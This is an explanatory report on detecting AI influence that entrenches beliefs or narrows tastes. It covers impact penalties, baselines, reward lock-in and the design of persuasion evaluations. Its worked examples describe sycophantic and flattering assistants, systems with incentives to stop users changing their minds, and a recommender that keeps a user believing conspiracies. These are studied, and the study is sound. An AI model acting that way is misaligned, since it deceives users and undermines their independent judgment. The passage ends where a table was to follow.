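# Detecting AI influence that keeps people's beliefs and tastes from changing

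## What impact penalties measure, and what entrenchment and narrowing are

An impact penalty lowers an AI system's reward according to how much the system changes its surroundings. Researchers developed it for reinforcement learning, in which a system (the "agent") tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. Designers can seldom list everything the agent should leave alone during a task, so the penalty discourages change in general. Some researchers have since proposed penalizing a recommender or chatbot for how far it shifts what its users believe or like. This works poorly for influence that prevents change, as when an assistant agrees with its user or a feed shows more of the same, and the user keeps a belief or taste that would otherwise have changed.

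The standard illustration is a vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent that has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, with a vase standing in the shortest path. The reward covers speed and nothing else, so the agent walks straight through the vase. Their remedy is to give the agent, at every time step, the task reward minus a weighted penalty:

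$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the state it is compared with. The function $d$ measures the difference between these two states, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that difference. Suppose the direct route has a reward of 10 but breaks a vase, which carries a penalty of 5, while the detour has a reward of 8 and no penalty. The direct route then nets only 5, so the agent takes the detour. If the task is instead to make an omelette, with a reward of 50 and a penalty of 5 for breaking the eggs, the agent still cooks. A flat ban on irreversible changes would also save the vase, but it would forbid the omelette however large the reward.

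The comparison state $s'$ is the *baseline* for measuring an effect, and the rule $d$ is the *deviation measure*. A designer chooses them separately and can get either one wrong while getting the other right. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a deviation measure that depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline. Breaking one vase makes that impossible, as does breaking a hundred, so both receive the same maximum penalty.

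The baseline is usually one of three. A *static baseline* is the state of the world when the agent started work. An *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. A *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still considers these three and adopts the stepwise one. The choice hardly matters in a quiet room with one vase, because the vase stays where it is unless the agent knocks it over.

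Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace the idea of penalizing change itself to the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large disturbance is probably bad. They add that an agent's impact can also be neutral or even good, and that the size of a change does not determine whether it is bad, neutral or good.

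### When the thing disturbed is a belief or a taste

People's beliefs and tastes change all the time, with or without a recommender. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects the psychological evidence for this: values differ between generations, priorities shift as people age, and hunger or scarcity alters what someone wants within the hour. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) applies the side-effects approach to feeds. It represents a user's tastes at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$, which can drift, and the value of an item $x$ to that user as the product $u_t^T x$.

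The starting point therefore differs from the undisturbed course of events, which it never did for the vase. A *natural-change baseline* is what the person would have come to believe or like without the system's influence, and the inaction baseline is its usual formal version. Carroll and colleagues warned that blindly minimising the distance from a user's initial tastes would produce a system that actively tries to keep those tastes static.

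No one can observe a belief directly. A recommender's logs hold the lists it displayed and the items the user picked. To infer tastes from those picks, Carroll and colleagues need a "choice model", an assumption about how tastes lead to choices. They tested their method on simulated users because real users' true tastes aren't available to check an estimate against. Researchers can ask people directly, but the wording of the question can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, even though the odds are identical.

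Kanwal and Tran write the deviation for this setting as a distance between two expected states of a person's preferences, $\theta_t$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The policy $\pi$ is how the system actually behaves, and $\pi_0$ is a reference policy. The method caps both the gap at each step and the total over time. Like the vase formula, this one has a baseline and a deviation measure, but both are now much harder to specify, because the person's actual preferences are hidden and the preferences under $\pi_0$ come from a history that never happened.

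The penalty's assumption that change is harmful is also weaker for beliefs than for household objects. A householder put the vase where it is on purpose, but nobody arranges their beliefs with that much care, and some of those beliefs are false. A large change of mind therefore shouldn't be presumed harmful, and a lack of change doesn't show that things are well.

### Entrenchment, narrowing and sycophancy

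*Entrenchment* is influence that keeps a belief or taste in place when it would otherwise have changed. For example, a man is convinced that renting is a waste of money. On his own, he would have compared the costs in spring and become undecided. Instead, he asks an AI assistant about mortgages every few weeks, gets another argument for buying each time, and is still convinced in June.

Other papers use similar terms differently. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines lock-in as the *irreversible* entrenchment of a belief across a whole population, with the alternatives fading until nobody holds them. Entrenchment in this report can be reversible, so the man with the mortgage counts even though he may change his mind in November. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies "belief entrenchment" to the reasoning of language models, where it means how well the prior belief alone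 predicts the change in belief. The score is the slope of a regression of the changes on the prior beliefs. It picks up beliefs that reinforce themselves, but it would miss beliefs that simply don't move, because the slope is zero when no belief changes.

*Narrowing* is a reduction in the range of content, views or options a person meets. For example, a woman opens three articles about her local football club, and a month later her news app shows her little else. The town council stories she used to skim have gone. The familiar terms "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" don't quite describe this. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) quotes a common definition of an echo chamber as an environment where repeated contact with like-minded people or sources *reinforces* an opinion, so the term already includes an effect on belief. The review says filter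 bubbles come from personalised recommendations that give users content similar to what they already believe. That is closer to narrowing, but it doesn't cover the football example, which involves an interest rather than a belief.

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or validate users beyond what the facts support. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, similarly define it as a tendency to match a user's stated or implied beliefs, often at the expense of truth. In an everyday case, someone tells a chatbot their side of an argument with a sister, and it replies that they were right to be hurt and that setting boundaries is healthy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, and that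 people who received them were less willing to repair the conflict.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts praise and validation as sycophantic only when they could mislead the user, for instance by replacing a correction. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a growing distinction between "substantive" sycophancy, where the model's judgment shifts with the user's view, and "social" sycophancy, which covers flattery, excessive validation and going along with the user's framing. Social sycophancy can leave the model's judgment unchanged, and whether it is inappropriate depends on the situation. A test that looks only for changed answers will therefore pass a chatbot that gives the right answer with so much reassurance that the user never takes it in.

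### From output to exposure to belief

Sycophancy, narrowing and entrenchment concern successive links in a chain. Sycophancy concerns *output*, which is what the system shows or says. Narrowing concerns *exposure*, which is what the person actually meets, from all sources. Entrenchment concerns *belief* or taste, which is what the person ends up believing or liking. Output is easy to measure, but it isn't enough to infer a person's exposure, and exposure isn't enough to infer their beliefs or tastes.

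A system's output doesn't fully determine a person's exposure, because people choose what to read. *Users choose to engage with more partisan news* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023) compared the links that Google Search displayed with the links people selected, and found the selected ones more partisan. (The paper calls the displayed links "exposure", which this report calls output, and the selected links "engagement".) An audit of the results page alone would have understated how one-sided those people's reading was. An audit of output can also overstate narrowing. If a feed shows only one party's videos but its user hears the other party's case from colleagues, that user's exposure has hardly narrowed. The gap between output and exposure is smaller with a chatbot, since people generally read the reply they asked for, but they can still ask someone else.

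Changing what people see need not change what they believe, either. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on a custom-built imitation of YouTube, with 8,883 participants in all. In three of them, participants chose each next video from four recommendations. For some people, most of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched; for others, the four were evenly split. The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes to gun control or the minimum wage. This is good evidence that viewing can shift without opinion shifting over a sitting of 15 to 30 minutes, but weak evidence about entrenchment, which would block changes that take months. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that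 their design does not address long-term exposure.

Confusing the links also explains some of the disagreement in the field. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies of echo chambers. Studies that looked at who connects with whom, or that applied computational methods to social media data, often found echo chambers, while surveys and other work on people's wider media environment tended not to. Both sets of findings can be right, because a person can have like-minded contacts on one platform and still get varied news overall.

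### Three outcomes that look alike

Suppose three people rate the same claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), once in January and once in June, and use an assistant in between. The figures are invented, and no real study could fill in the last column of numbers for an individual.

| Person | January | June | June, had there been no assistant | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
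| Ana | 70 | 70 | 70 | No influence |
| Ben | 70 | 70 | 50 | Influence that left the belief where it was |
| Carla | 70 | 85 | 70 | Influence that made the belief more extreme |

Public worry about radicalisation focuses on cases like Carla's, and a before-and-after survey would at least show that she changed. The same survey would produce identical records for Ana and Ben, so a study that reports "no change in attitudes" after six months may have included many people like either of them.

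People can also become more certain of a belief without changing what they believe. Batista and Griffiths consider a perfectly rational learner who tells a chatbot a guess, receives examples generated to fit it, and treats them as independent evidence. Averaged over many such learners, the spread of opinion doesn't change and no one gets closer to the truth, but each learner becomes surer of their initial guess. A questionnaire that measures what people believe but not how sure they are will miss this change.

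A broken vase leaves shards that anyone can see, but the harm to Ben is that he did not come to think what he otherwise would have, and no record of him, however detailed, contains that. The nearest substitute is a comparison group. When Batista and Griffiths had people work out a hidden number rule with an AI agent, 5.9 per cent of those using an unmodified chatbot found it, against 29.5 per cent of those who saw number sequences chosen without regard to their guesses. Without the second group, the lower figure would have looked like the result of a hard puzzle. The difference shows that the chatbot's way of responding kept some people from finding the rule, but not which people, because those who would have found it and those who never would have gave the same wrong answers.

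## Why scoring against the starting point rewards holding people still

A static baseline is the easiest of the three to obtain because it requires only one survey, on the user's first day. But if a belief was going to change anyway, a system that stops the change gets the best score.

An example with invented numbers makes this concrete. A person gives a false claim a credence of 0.80, meaning that they think it 80 per cent likely to be true. The ordinary evidence they come across is mixed, and every week it closes 10 per cent of the gap between their credence and 0.50. That takes them to 0.77 after one week and 0.743 after two. After $t$ weeks their credence is

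$$b_t = 0.50 + 0.30 \times 0.9^t$$

which comes to about 0.585 after twelve weeks. Five assistants would leave this person in five different places. The static score is the distance between the person's final credence and 0.80.

| Assistant | What it does | Credence after 12 weeks | Static score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | Backs the claim just enough to cancel each week's evidence | 0.80 | 0 |
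| Flattering | Praises the person's judgment and adds to their confidence | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Silent | Never touches the subject | 0.585 | 0.215 |
| Persuading | Argues against the claim | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Tutoring | Teaches the person to check the evidence | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The tutoring assistant leaves the person closest to the truth but gets the worst score. A cautious designer might accept that to discourage manipulation, but the silent assistant's score is harder to justify. It does nothing, yet it scores 0.215 because the person changes their own mind, while the agreeing assistant scores a perfect 0. Even the flattering assistant, which leaves the person surer of a falsehood than before, gets a better score than the silent assistant, at less than half of 0.215.

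Each week, the evidence lowers the person's belief by 0.03 and the agreeing assistant raises it by 0.03, so the assistant's upward influence totals 0.36 over the twelve weeks. The score doesn't reflect this influence because the two changes cancel. If the score becomes a penalty with weight $\beta$, an assistant that lets the person drift needs $0.215\beta$ more task reward than the agreeing one to match its total reward. The penalty therefore rewards the assistant for interfering, and a designer who raises $\beta$ to make the system more careful strengthens that incentive.

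### The sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues built a miniature version of this problem and trained agents on it. In a sushi restaurant on a small grid, a conveyor belt carries one dish, which moves one square to the right after every action the agent takes. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, a customer eats it. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, with no penalty for moving. It can get there by going left and then down, which leaves the dish alone, or by stepping into the dish's square, which knocks the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps. The researchers wanted the agent to reach the goal and let the customer eat.

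With no penalty, the agent had no reason to prefer either route, and it left the sushi alone most of the time. It scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 means taking the sushi off the belt.

The researchers then combined each baseline with three deviation measures. *Unreachability* asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. It equals $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, where the reachability $R(x; y)$ is 1 if the agent is already at $y$, smaller the more steps lie between, and 0 if the agent can never get there. *Relative reachability* considers every state $s$ in the environment and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

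$$\text{relative reachability} = \operatorname{mean}_{s}\ \max\{0,\ R(\text{baseline}; s) - R(\text{now}; s)\}$$

*Attainable utility* replaces the states with a set of arbitrary reward functions and averages the change in how well the agent could do on each.

With a starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both produced agents that took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish, and both measures count that as a loss compared with the start, regardless of who caused it. Taking the dish away from the customer keeps some of those states within reach. Since the two routes were otherwise equally good, even a slight penalty could determine which one the agent took. The researchers tried eight values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300, and even the one that gave the best behaviour scored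 0.

The unreachability penalty did not produce the interference, but only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did. The penalty was therefore at its maximum of 1 on both routes and did not affect the choice. The same insensitivity made one broken vase as bad as a hundred. It would do little to protect beliefs from interference, because an assistant can often talk a person who has drifted to 0.70 back up to 0.80. The starting point stays within reach, so a penalty that counts the steps back to it would grow as the person drifts.

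Under the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines, all three measures came close to the best possible score. The customer would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. However, the researchers gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, and nobody has such a model of a person. The inaction baseline can also lead to offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own good work to get back to the baseline.

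The starting-state baseline sometimes works well. In a companion experiment, the belt carried a vase that would break at the end, and the agent's task was to take it off. Penalties with a starting-state baseline did well there because the vase was better off as it started than as it would have ended up. Similarly, an assistant would help someone about to fall for a scam by keeping them sceptical. A static score can't distinguish that person from the one with the false belief, because it doesn't include how either person's beliefs would have changed without the assistant.

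### When a penalty creates an interference incentive

Both routes were equally long in that experiment, but an agent can also interfere when doing so means taking a longer path. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) used a version of the restaurant in which the fastest path leaves the sushi alone. The agent received a bonus, instead of a penalty, for every hypothetical future task it would still be able to carry out. It took the longer path and interfered with the sushi once per episode on average. When the researchers restricted the bonus to tasks that would have remained possible by default, the interference stopped. They also tested a version that might scale to larger problems, in which a neural network estimates the bonus. There the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode with the unrestricted bonus and 0.05 times with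 the restricted one.

The paper also turns the idea into a definition. A *baseline policy* $\pi'$ is the default course of action, such as doing nothing, and interference is any departure from it for a purpose other than the current task. To test for it, set the task reward to zero, so that only the extra reward (the bonus, or the penalty with a minus sign) remains. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the total extra reward, with later amounts discounted, that a policy $\pi$ can expect from the starting state. There is an *interference incentive* if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ does better than the default:

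$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

In plain terms, a system with no job to do would still gain by acting.

The static penalty meets this definition in the running example. The default is silence, and the extra reward each week is $-\beta$ times the distance from 0.80. Ignoring discounting, silence earns a total of $-1.66\beta$ over the twelve weeks, because the penalty grows as the person drifts, while agreement earns 0. So even an assistant with no other task would start agreeing.

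A two-state example shows how little it takes to create the incentive. An agent starts in state $x_0$. Action $a$ moves it to $x_1$ permanently, action $b$ keeps it where it is, and the default is always to take $a$. A future task might require it to be in $x_0$, with probability $F(0)$, or in $x_1$, with probability $F(1)$. From $x_0$ it can do either, since $x_1$ is one step away, but from $x_1$ it can do only the second. Subtracting the default's total from the total for staying put leaves a positive multiple of $F(0) - (1-\gamma)F(1)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent therefore gains by staying put whenever

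$$F(0) > (1 - \gamma)\,F(1)$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.99, staying put scores higher unless the second task is at least a hundred times as likely as the first. If $x_0$ represents a taste that someone is about to outgrow permanently, a system that is rewarded for staying able to serve both the old taste and the new one has a reason to delay the change, even if it rates the new taste as far more likely to matter.

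Krakovna and colleagues prove that their corrected bonus removes the incentive, so no policy beats the default. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, where the same action always has the same result, and a given baseline policy, but neither assumption holds very well for people.

### Reward lock-in

A system can also hold people in place without any impact penalty, if its reward keeps using their original preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write $\theta_t$ for a person's cognitive state at time $t$, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. $R_\theta$ is the rating that a person in state $\theta$ would give to what the system does. The *initial-reward objective* uses the first state throughout, so training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of these ratings:

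$$R_{\theta_0}(\text{first step}) + R_{\theta_0}(\text{second step}) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(\text{last step})$$

A developer can end up with this objective by first recording what a user wants and then training the system to satisfy that fixed record over many interactions. The method is appealing because a system that gets no credit for satisfying the user's future wants should have no reason to tamper with them.

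Their first counterexample is a therapy chatbot. In January, the developer learns a personal reward model from the preferences of a user, Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The developer then trains the chatbot in simulated conversations to score well on that model. The chatbot will probably encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have questioned them later. This doesn't require any intent to keep him ill, because the chatbot is giving him what he rated highly in January. By June, that may be the main thing preventing him from thinking differently.

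In the second example, a system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them puts him in an "influenced" state, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" one. The natural Bob rates being shown the theories at −100. The influenced Bob rates it at 100, and rates being left alone at −100. If Bob is in his natural state when the developer records his preferences, the initial-reward objective is harmless, because the best policy is to do nothing.

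If Bob is already influenced when the developer records his ratings, the highest-scoring policy is to show him conspiracies at every step, which keeps him influenced. Judged by those initial ratings, this policy earns 1,200 over twelve steps, while leaving him alone earns −1,200, even though he would recover after a single step if left alone. If he recovered anyway, influencing him again would still score higher, and his new wish to be left in peace would not count. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, and describe the person as "unnaturally kept" with a particular reward function.

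A third case is a cooperative cooking game in which a robot can block an experience that would change a human player's tastes. The player starts out caring only about delivering plates of soup, but handling an onion would make them enjoy working with onions too. A robot trained on the initial-reward objective has an incentive to stand in the way before the player can put an onion in a pot, even where letting them do so would increase the reward. A feed would have the same effect, without arguing with the listener, if it never showed them the kind of music they were about to discover.

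Periodically retraining the system on a fresh record of preferences may not solve this problem, because the system has been influencing the person who supplies that record. If Bob is asked what he wants after he has been influenced, he asks for more conspiracies.

Updating a static baseline has the same weakness. Suppose the operator in the running example surveys the person every four weeks and resets the baseline to the new answer. The agreeing assistant scores 0 each time, because the answer is always 0.80. The silent assistant scores 0.103, then 0.068, then 0.044, which adds up to the same 0.215 as before. Frequent surveys update the starting point, but they can't reveal a change that the assistant has already prevented.

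However, the initial-reward objective does not always keep people from changing. Derek, another character in the paper, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The objective favours pushing him into that life and keeping him there, because the original Derek would have approved. A static penalty on his preferences would discourage that push. The objective and the penalty favour the same actions in cases like Bob's, where the actions that satisfy the original preferences also preserve them.

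Lock-in isn't always clearly bad, either. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI trainer that nudges a tired woman, Diana, to exercise, though she wants the nudges only once she has more energy. If the developer records her preferences on an energetic day, the objective favours nudging her indefinitely. Many people would find this much less troubling than what happens to Bob, although the mathematics is identical. The equations can show that a system has an incentive to keep someone from changing, but whether that wrongs the person depends on facts the equations don't include.

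These cases are all constructed, so they show what the objective rewards but not how often real systems behave this way. The paper likens the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings to a different objective, which judges a whole interaction by the person's state at the end. That objective encourages flattery and persuasion more directly than it encourages lock-in. The initial-reward objective more closely matches training over long series of conversations against a fixed model of the user.

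### How persuasion evaluations score people

This error matters because some tests measure influence this way. In a persuasion evaluation, researchers have a model argue for a position and record how far people's views move. Google includes results from one in the model card, or public fact sheet, for Gemini 3 Pro.

Some evaluations score people against their own starting point. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. In the first of four experiments, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The main outcome was the change in belief from before the conversation to after it. The researchers did not include a control group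 that had no conversation about their theory, because similar earlier studies had found essentially no change in people who talked to the AI about something unrelated.

That is a good reason when the study covers a single conversation. The person in the running example moves only 0.03 in a week on their own, so they would hardly move during one chat, and the static and natural-change baselines would nearly coincide. The same design would go badly wrong in a twelve-week study, because the person would have moved 0.215 without any help, and a before-and-after score would count all of that movement as the silent assistant's effect.

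*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) also measures belief before and after sessions of about twenty minutes. It reports a mean absolute shift of 15.7 points for conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 15.8 in a repeat with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An absolute shift counts movement in either direction as influence and no movement as no influence, so it is the static score from the running example. If a model talked some participants out of a change they were about to make, those participants would lower the average.

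Other evaluations use a control group. The largest considered here, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 76,977 people in Britain and 707 political issues. Participants gave their opinion before and after, but the researchers define the persuasive effect as the difference in final opinion between people the model tried to persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This difference averaged 9.4 percentage points. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a study of 171 people, compares the change in belief after persuasive dialogues with the change after control dialogues. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison of a chatbot with a human persuader and a placebo.

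A control group can in principle reveal prevented change, because its members remain free to change their minds, but they need time to do so. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied lasted nine minutes on average. Their follow-up found 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect still present after a month, a period in which people might also change their minds for other reasons. The effect was larger among people who had initially disagreed with the model's position, at 15.2 points in the average condition. Someone looking for entrenchment would focus on people who had already agreed, and test whether the conversation made them slower than the control group to change their minds over the following months.

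The evaluation behind the Gemini 3 Pro results mixes the two approaches. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after either chatting with the model or turning over a set of information cards. Those who began neutral or on the side being argued for counted as influenced if their belief became stronger, and those who began on the other side counted if they crossed the midpoint. The researchers then compared the odds of each outcome between the AI groups and the card group.

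The study has a control group, but it first sorts people by how they moved from their own starting point, which discards information about prevented change. Ben, from the earlier table, stays at 70 with the assistant and would have fallen to 50 without it. Suppose he talks to a model that argues for his existing view. His belief has not become stronger, so he does not count as influenced. Had he been in the control group and fallen to 50, he would not have counted there either. The study codes these two outcomes the same way even though they are 20 points apart, and adding more participants would not recover the difference.

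The cards aren't a neutral baseline either, because they also argued for one side. In the health studies, people who talked to a model that hadn't been explicitly told to manipulate them were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because the study presented them as reviews from focus groups. A low figure on this test can therefore mean that the model had little effect or that the cards had a large one.

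Some evaluations use simulated listeners instead of people. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), one language model tries to persuade another that plays a person. A judge checks after every reply whether the persuasion has succeeded, and the conversation ends when it has or after seven rounds. A listener who doesn't change position counts as a failure to persuade. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) scores whether a model attempts to persuade a simulated listener, whose initial belief the researchers set as a number out of 100. An attempt score needs no baseline, but it can't show whether anyone's belief changed. In both evaluations, nothing outside the conversation, such as a newspaper or a friend, can change the listener's mind, so there is no natural change for the model to prevent.

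## Choosing a comparison: what the person would otherwise have come to think

A natural-change baseline uses the point the person would have reached without the system's influence, instead of their starting point. Measuring against this baseline first requires defining "without", which could mean that the system never existed, that it produced no output, or that something else did the same job.

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues fix the meaning by assuming a *do-nothing policy*, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system takes a null action at every step. They follow the person's cognitive state through time as a sequence $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$, where $H$ is the number of steps. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over these sequences when the system does nothing. A system with policy $\pi$ influences the person if its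 own distribution is different:

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Despite the word "reward", the definition covers beliefs as well as tastes, because a cognitive state includes both.

The inequality doesn't require the person to change. In the running example, the agreeing assistant produces the sequence 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, while the do-nothing policy produces 0.80, 0.77, 0.743. The sequences differ from the first week onward, so keeping the person at 0.80 counts as influence. Feeding conspiracy theories to Bob once he already believes them also counts, since he would recover after one step if left alone.

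The definition compares distributions, so it counts a change in the chance of an outcome as influence. Suppose people have a 40 per cent chance of giving up some belief by June on their own, and a 10 per cent chance if they use an assistant. The assistant influences them, even though most would have kept the belief anyway. Comparing chances also avoids a problem that Lindner and colleagues describe in highly sensitive environments, where almost any action leads to a state very different from the baseline. Someone who misses one article may read a different one next, and within months countless unimportant details of their life would be different, but the chances across a large group would change much less.

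The definition also covers the whole path of the person's view over time. An assistant that agrees for six weeks and then goes silent leaves the person at 0.80 in week six, when they would otherwise have been at 0.66. After a year the gap is about 0.001, too small for a survey to detect. But if the person signed a mortgage in week seven, the delay in changing their view harmed them.

The paper says that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person, whether intentionally or by accident. Its example is a system rewarded only for acting randomly. If random actions happen to change how people's preferences develop, the incentive exists, even though the objective has nothing to do with people. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to show that a chatbot was trying to keep anyone's beliefs in place.

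### The five assistants rescored

The definition gives only a yes or no, and any difference, however small, counts as a yes. The size of the influence can be measured as the distance between the person's final credence and 0.585, the credence they would have reached after twelve weeks of ordinary evidence.

| Assistant | Credence after 12 weeks | Static score | Natural-change score |
|---|---|---|---|
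| Agreeing | 0.80 | 0 | 0.215 |
| Flattering | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.315 |
| Silent | 0.585 | 0.215 | 0 |
| Persuading | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.215 |
| Tutoring | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.485 |

The silent assistant now gets the perfect score, and the agreeing one no longer does. No assistant can score better than the silent one, so the incentive to interfere is gone. The flattering assistant previously scored better than the silent one but now scores worse than both the silent and the agreeing assistants.

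The agreeing and persuading assistants still tie under the new scores, which looks odd. They tie because one leaves the person as far above the natural course as the other leaves them below it. Keeping the sign separates them, with +0.215 for the agreeing assistant and −0.215 for the persuading one, and a gap on the side of the person's original view suggests entrenchment. But the sign doesn't show which gap is worse. For a belief, that depends on whether the claim is true, a test that can't be applied to a taste in music.

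The tutoring assistant still ranks last. Carroll and colleagues list this as a drawback of tying a system's objective to natural evolution, because the system then no longer aims to help people do better than they would have done alone. They point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build teaching software or a therapy chatbot. The beliefs a person would have reached naturally may also be wrong. At 0.585, the person still thinks a false claim is more likely true than not, and an assistant that keeps someone sceptical of a scam scores badly if that person would otherwise have believed it.

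The offsetting problem applies to beliefs as well as vases. After teaching the person to check the evidence, the tutoring assistant could cut its score from 0.485 to 0 by talking them back into doubt.

### What to put in the system's place

The most literal comparison is with a world in which the person never had the system. Krakovna and colleagues mention this version, which earlier researchers defined by supposing that nobody ever turns the system on, but they adopt a simpler one in which the system is present and takes only null actions. Lindner and colleagues note that the two can differ because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. With an assistant, the difference could be large. The man who thinks renting is a waste of money might drop his weekend newspaper because he has a chatbot, and then miss the property pages even if the chatbot never mentioned housing. A comparison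 with a world without the system includes that loss, so it suits measuring a product's overall effect on people. A trial can approximate it by giving only some people access, provided that the rest don't absorb the same AI-written arguments from elsewhere.

The AI's absence is harder to picture when the AI runs a feed, because a feed has to show something. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues started from an ideal user who could see and process all the available content, instead of choosing from a short and slanted list. No such user exists, so they substituted a recommender that picks items at random, and called the changes in taste it produces *natural preference shifts*. An operator can run a random recommender, and it doesn't steer anyone towards anything. They treat the resulting changes as "safe shifts", which designers are willing to trust, and a large departure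 from them as a reason to investigate. They accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the method will also penalize some harmless systems.

However, the random feed is a poor stand-in for the ideal user, who sees everything and chooses. It shows a handful of items that nobody chose, and it is far broader than most people's reading. Say a site covers twenty topics, and a reader on her own follows four of them. A personalised feed shows her six, and a random feed shows her all twenty. The personalised feed has cut fourteen topics compared with the random feed, but added two compared with what she would read on her own. Almost any personalised feed will look narrow beside a random one, even if it has widened its reader's interests.

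Random selection also influences people. A random feed reflects the site's catalogue, so if a third of the videos are about celebrities, a third of the feed will be too. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, found that even completely random recommendations caused some drift in simulated users' interests, because users in the model became more interested in whatever they saw.

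An evaluator could instead keep the ideal user as the comparison and estimate what that user would come to believe. If someone who had read and understood everything would give the false claim a probability of 0.10, the tutoring assistant scores 0, the persuading one 0.27, the silent one 0.485, the agreeing one 0.70 and the flattering one 0.80. Many people will find that order more sensible. But the score now measures how far the person is from the truth, not how much the assistant influenced them, since the silent assistant gets 0.485 for doing nothing. Someone also has to know the truth to calculate it.

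Farquhar and colleagues recommend a *trusted default policy* for *delicate* parts of the world, meaning those that are hard to specify a goal for and easy to damage by deliberate action. They suggest political beliefs as a possible example. They advise forecasting how such a state would develop if the system followed a policy that its designers trust. In the running example, the assistant might set out the evidence on both sides in the same way for every user, whatever the user already thinks, rather than stay silent. This approach makes designers name and defend a particular behaviour, whereas calling a comparison "natural" can hide the judgment behind it.

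The forecast requires a good simulation of how people respond to the default policy. If there isn't one, Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a rule for how the state tends to develop on its own. As a last resort, they allow a fixed starting state when the designers expect little change. An error in such a rule can go unnoticed. In their test on simulated readers, they assumed that each reader's preference for their favourite kind of article grows slightly at every step. A feed that narrowed people's tastes at that rate would match the baseline and look harmless.

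Buyers and regulators often compare an assistant with something more ordinary, such as last year's model or the human adviser it replaces. In research on whether social media algorithms amplify certain content, the most common comparison may be a feed that shows the newest posts first, according to the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues. Other studies have used a different recommender, no platform at all, or random recommendations. An existing product is easy to observe, and the comparison matches a choice somebody really faces. But it measures one influence against another. A human adviser who depends on repeat business may also agree too readily. If an older and slightly less agreeable chatbot would have left the person at 0.75, the agreeing assistant scores 0.05 and the silent one 0.165, which repeats the static baseline's mistake.

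The choice of comparison thus decides which assistant looks best. All the figures in this table are invented:

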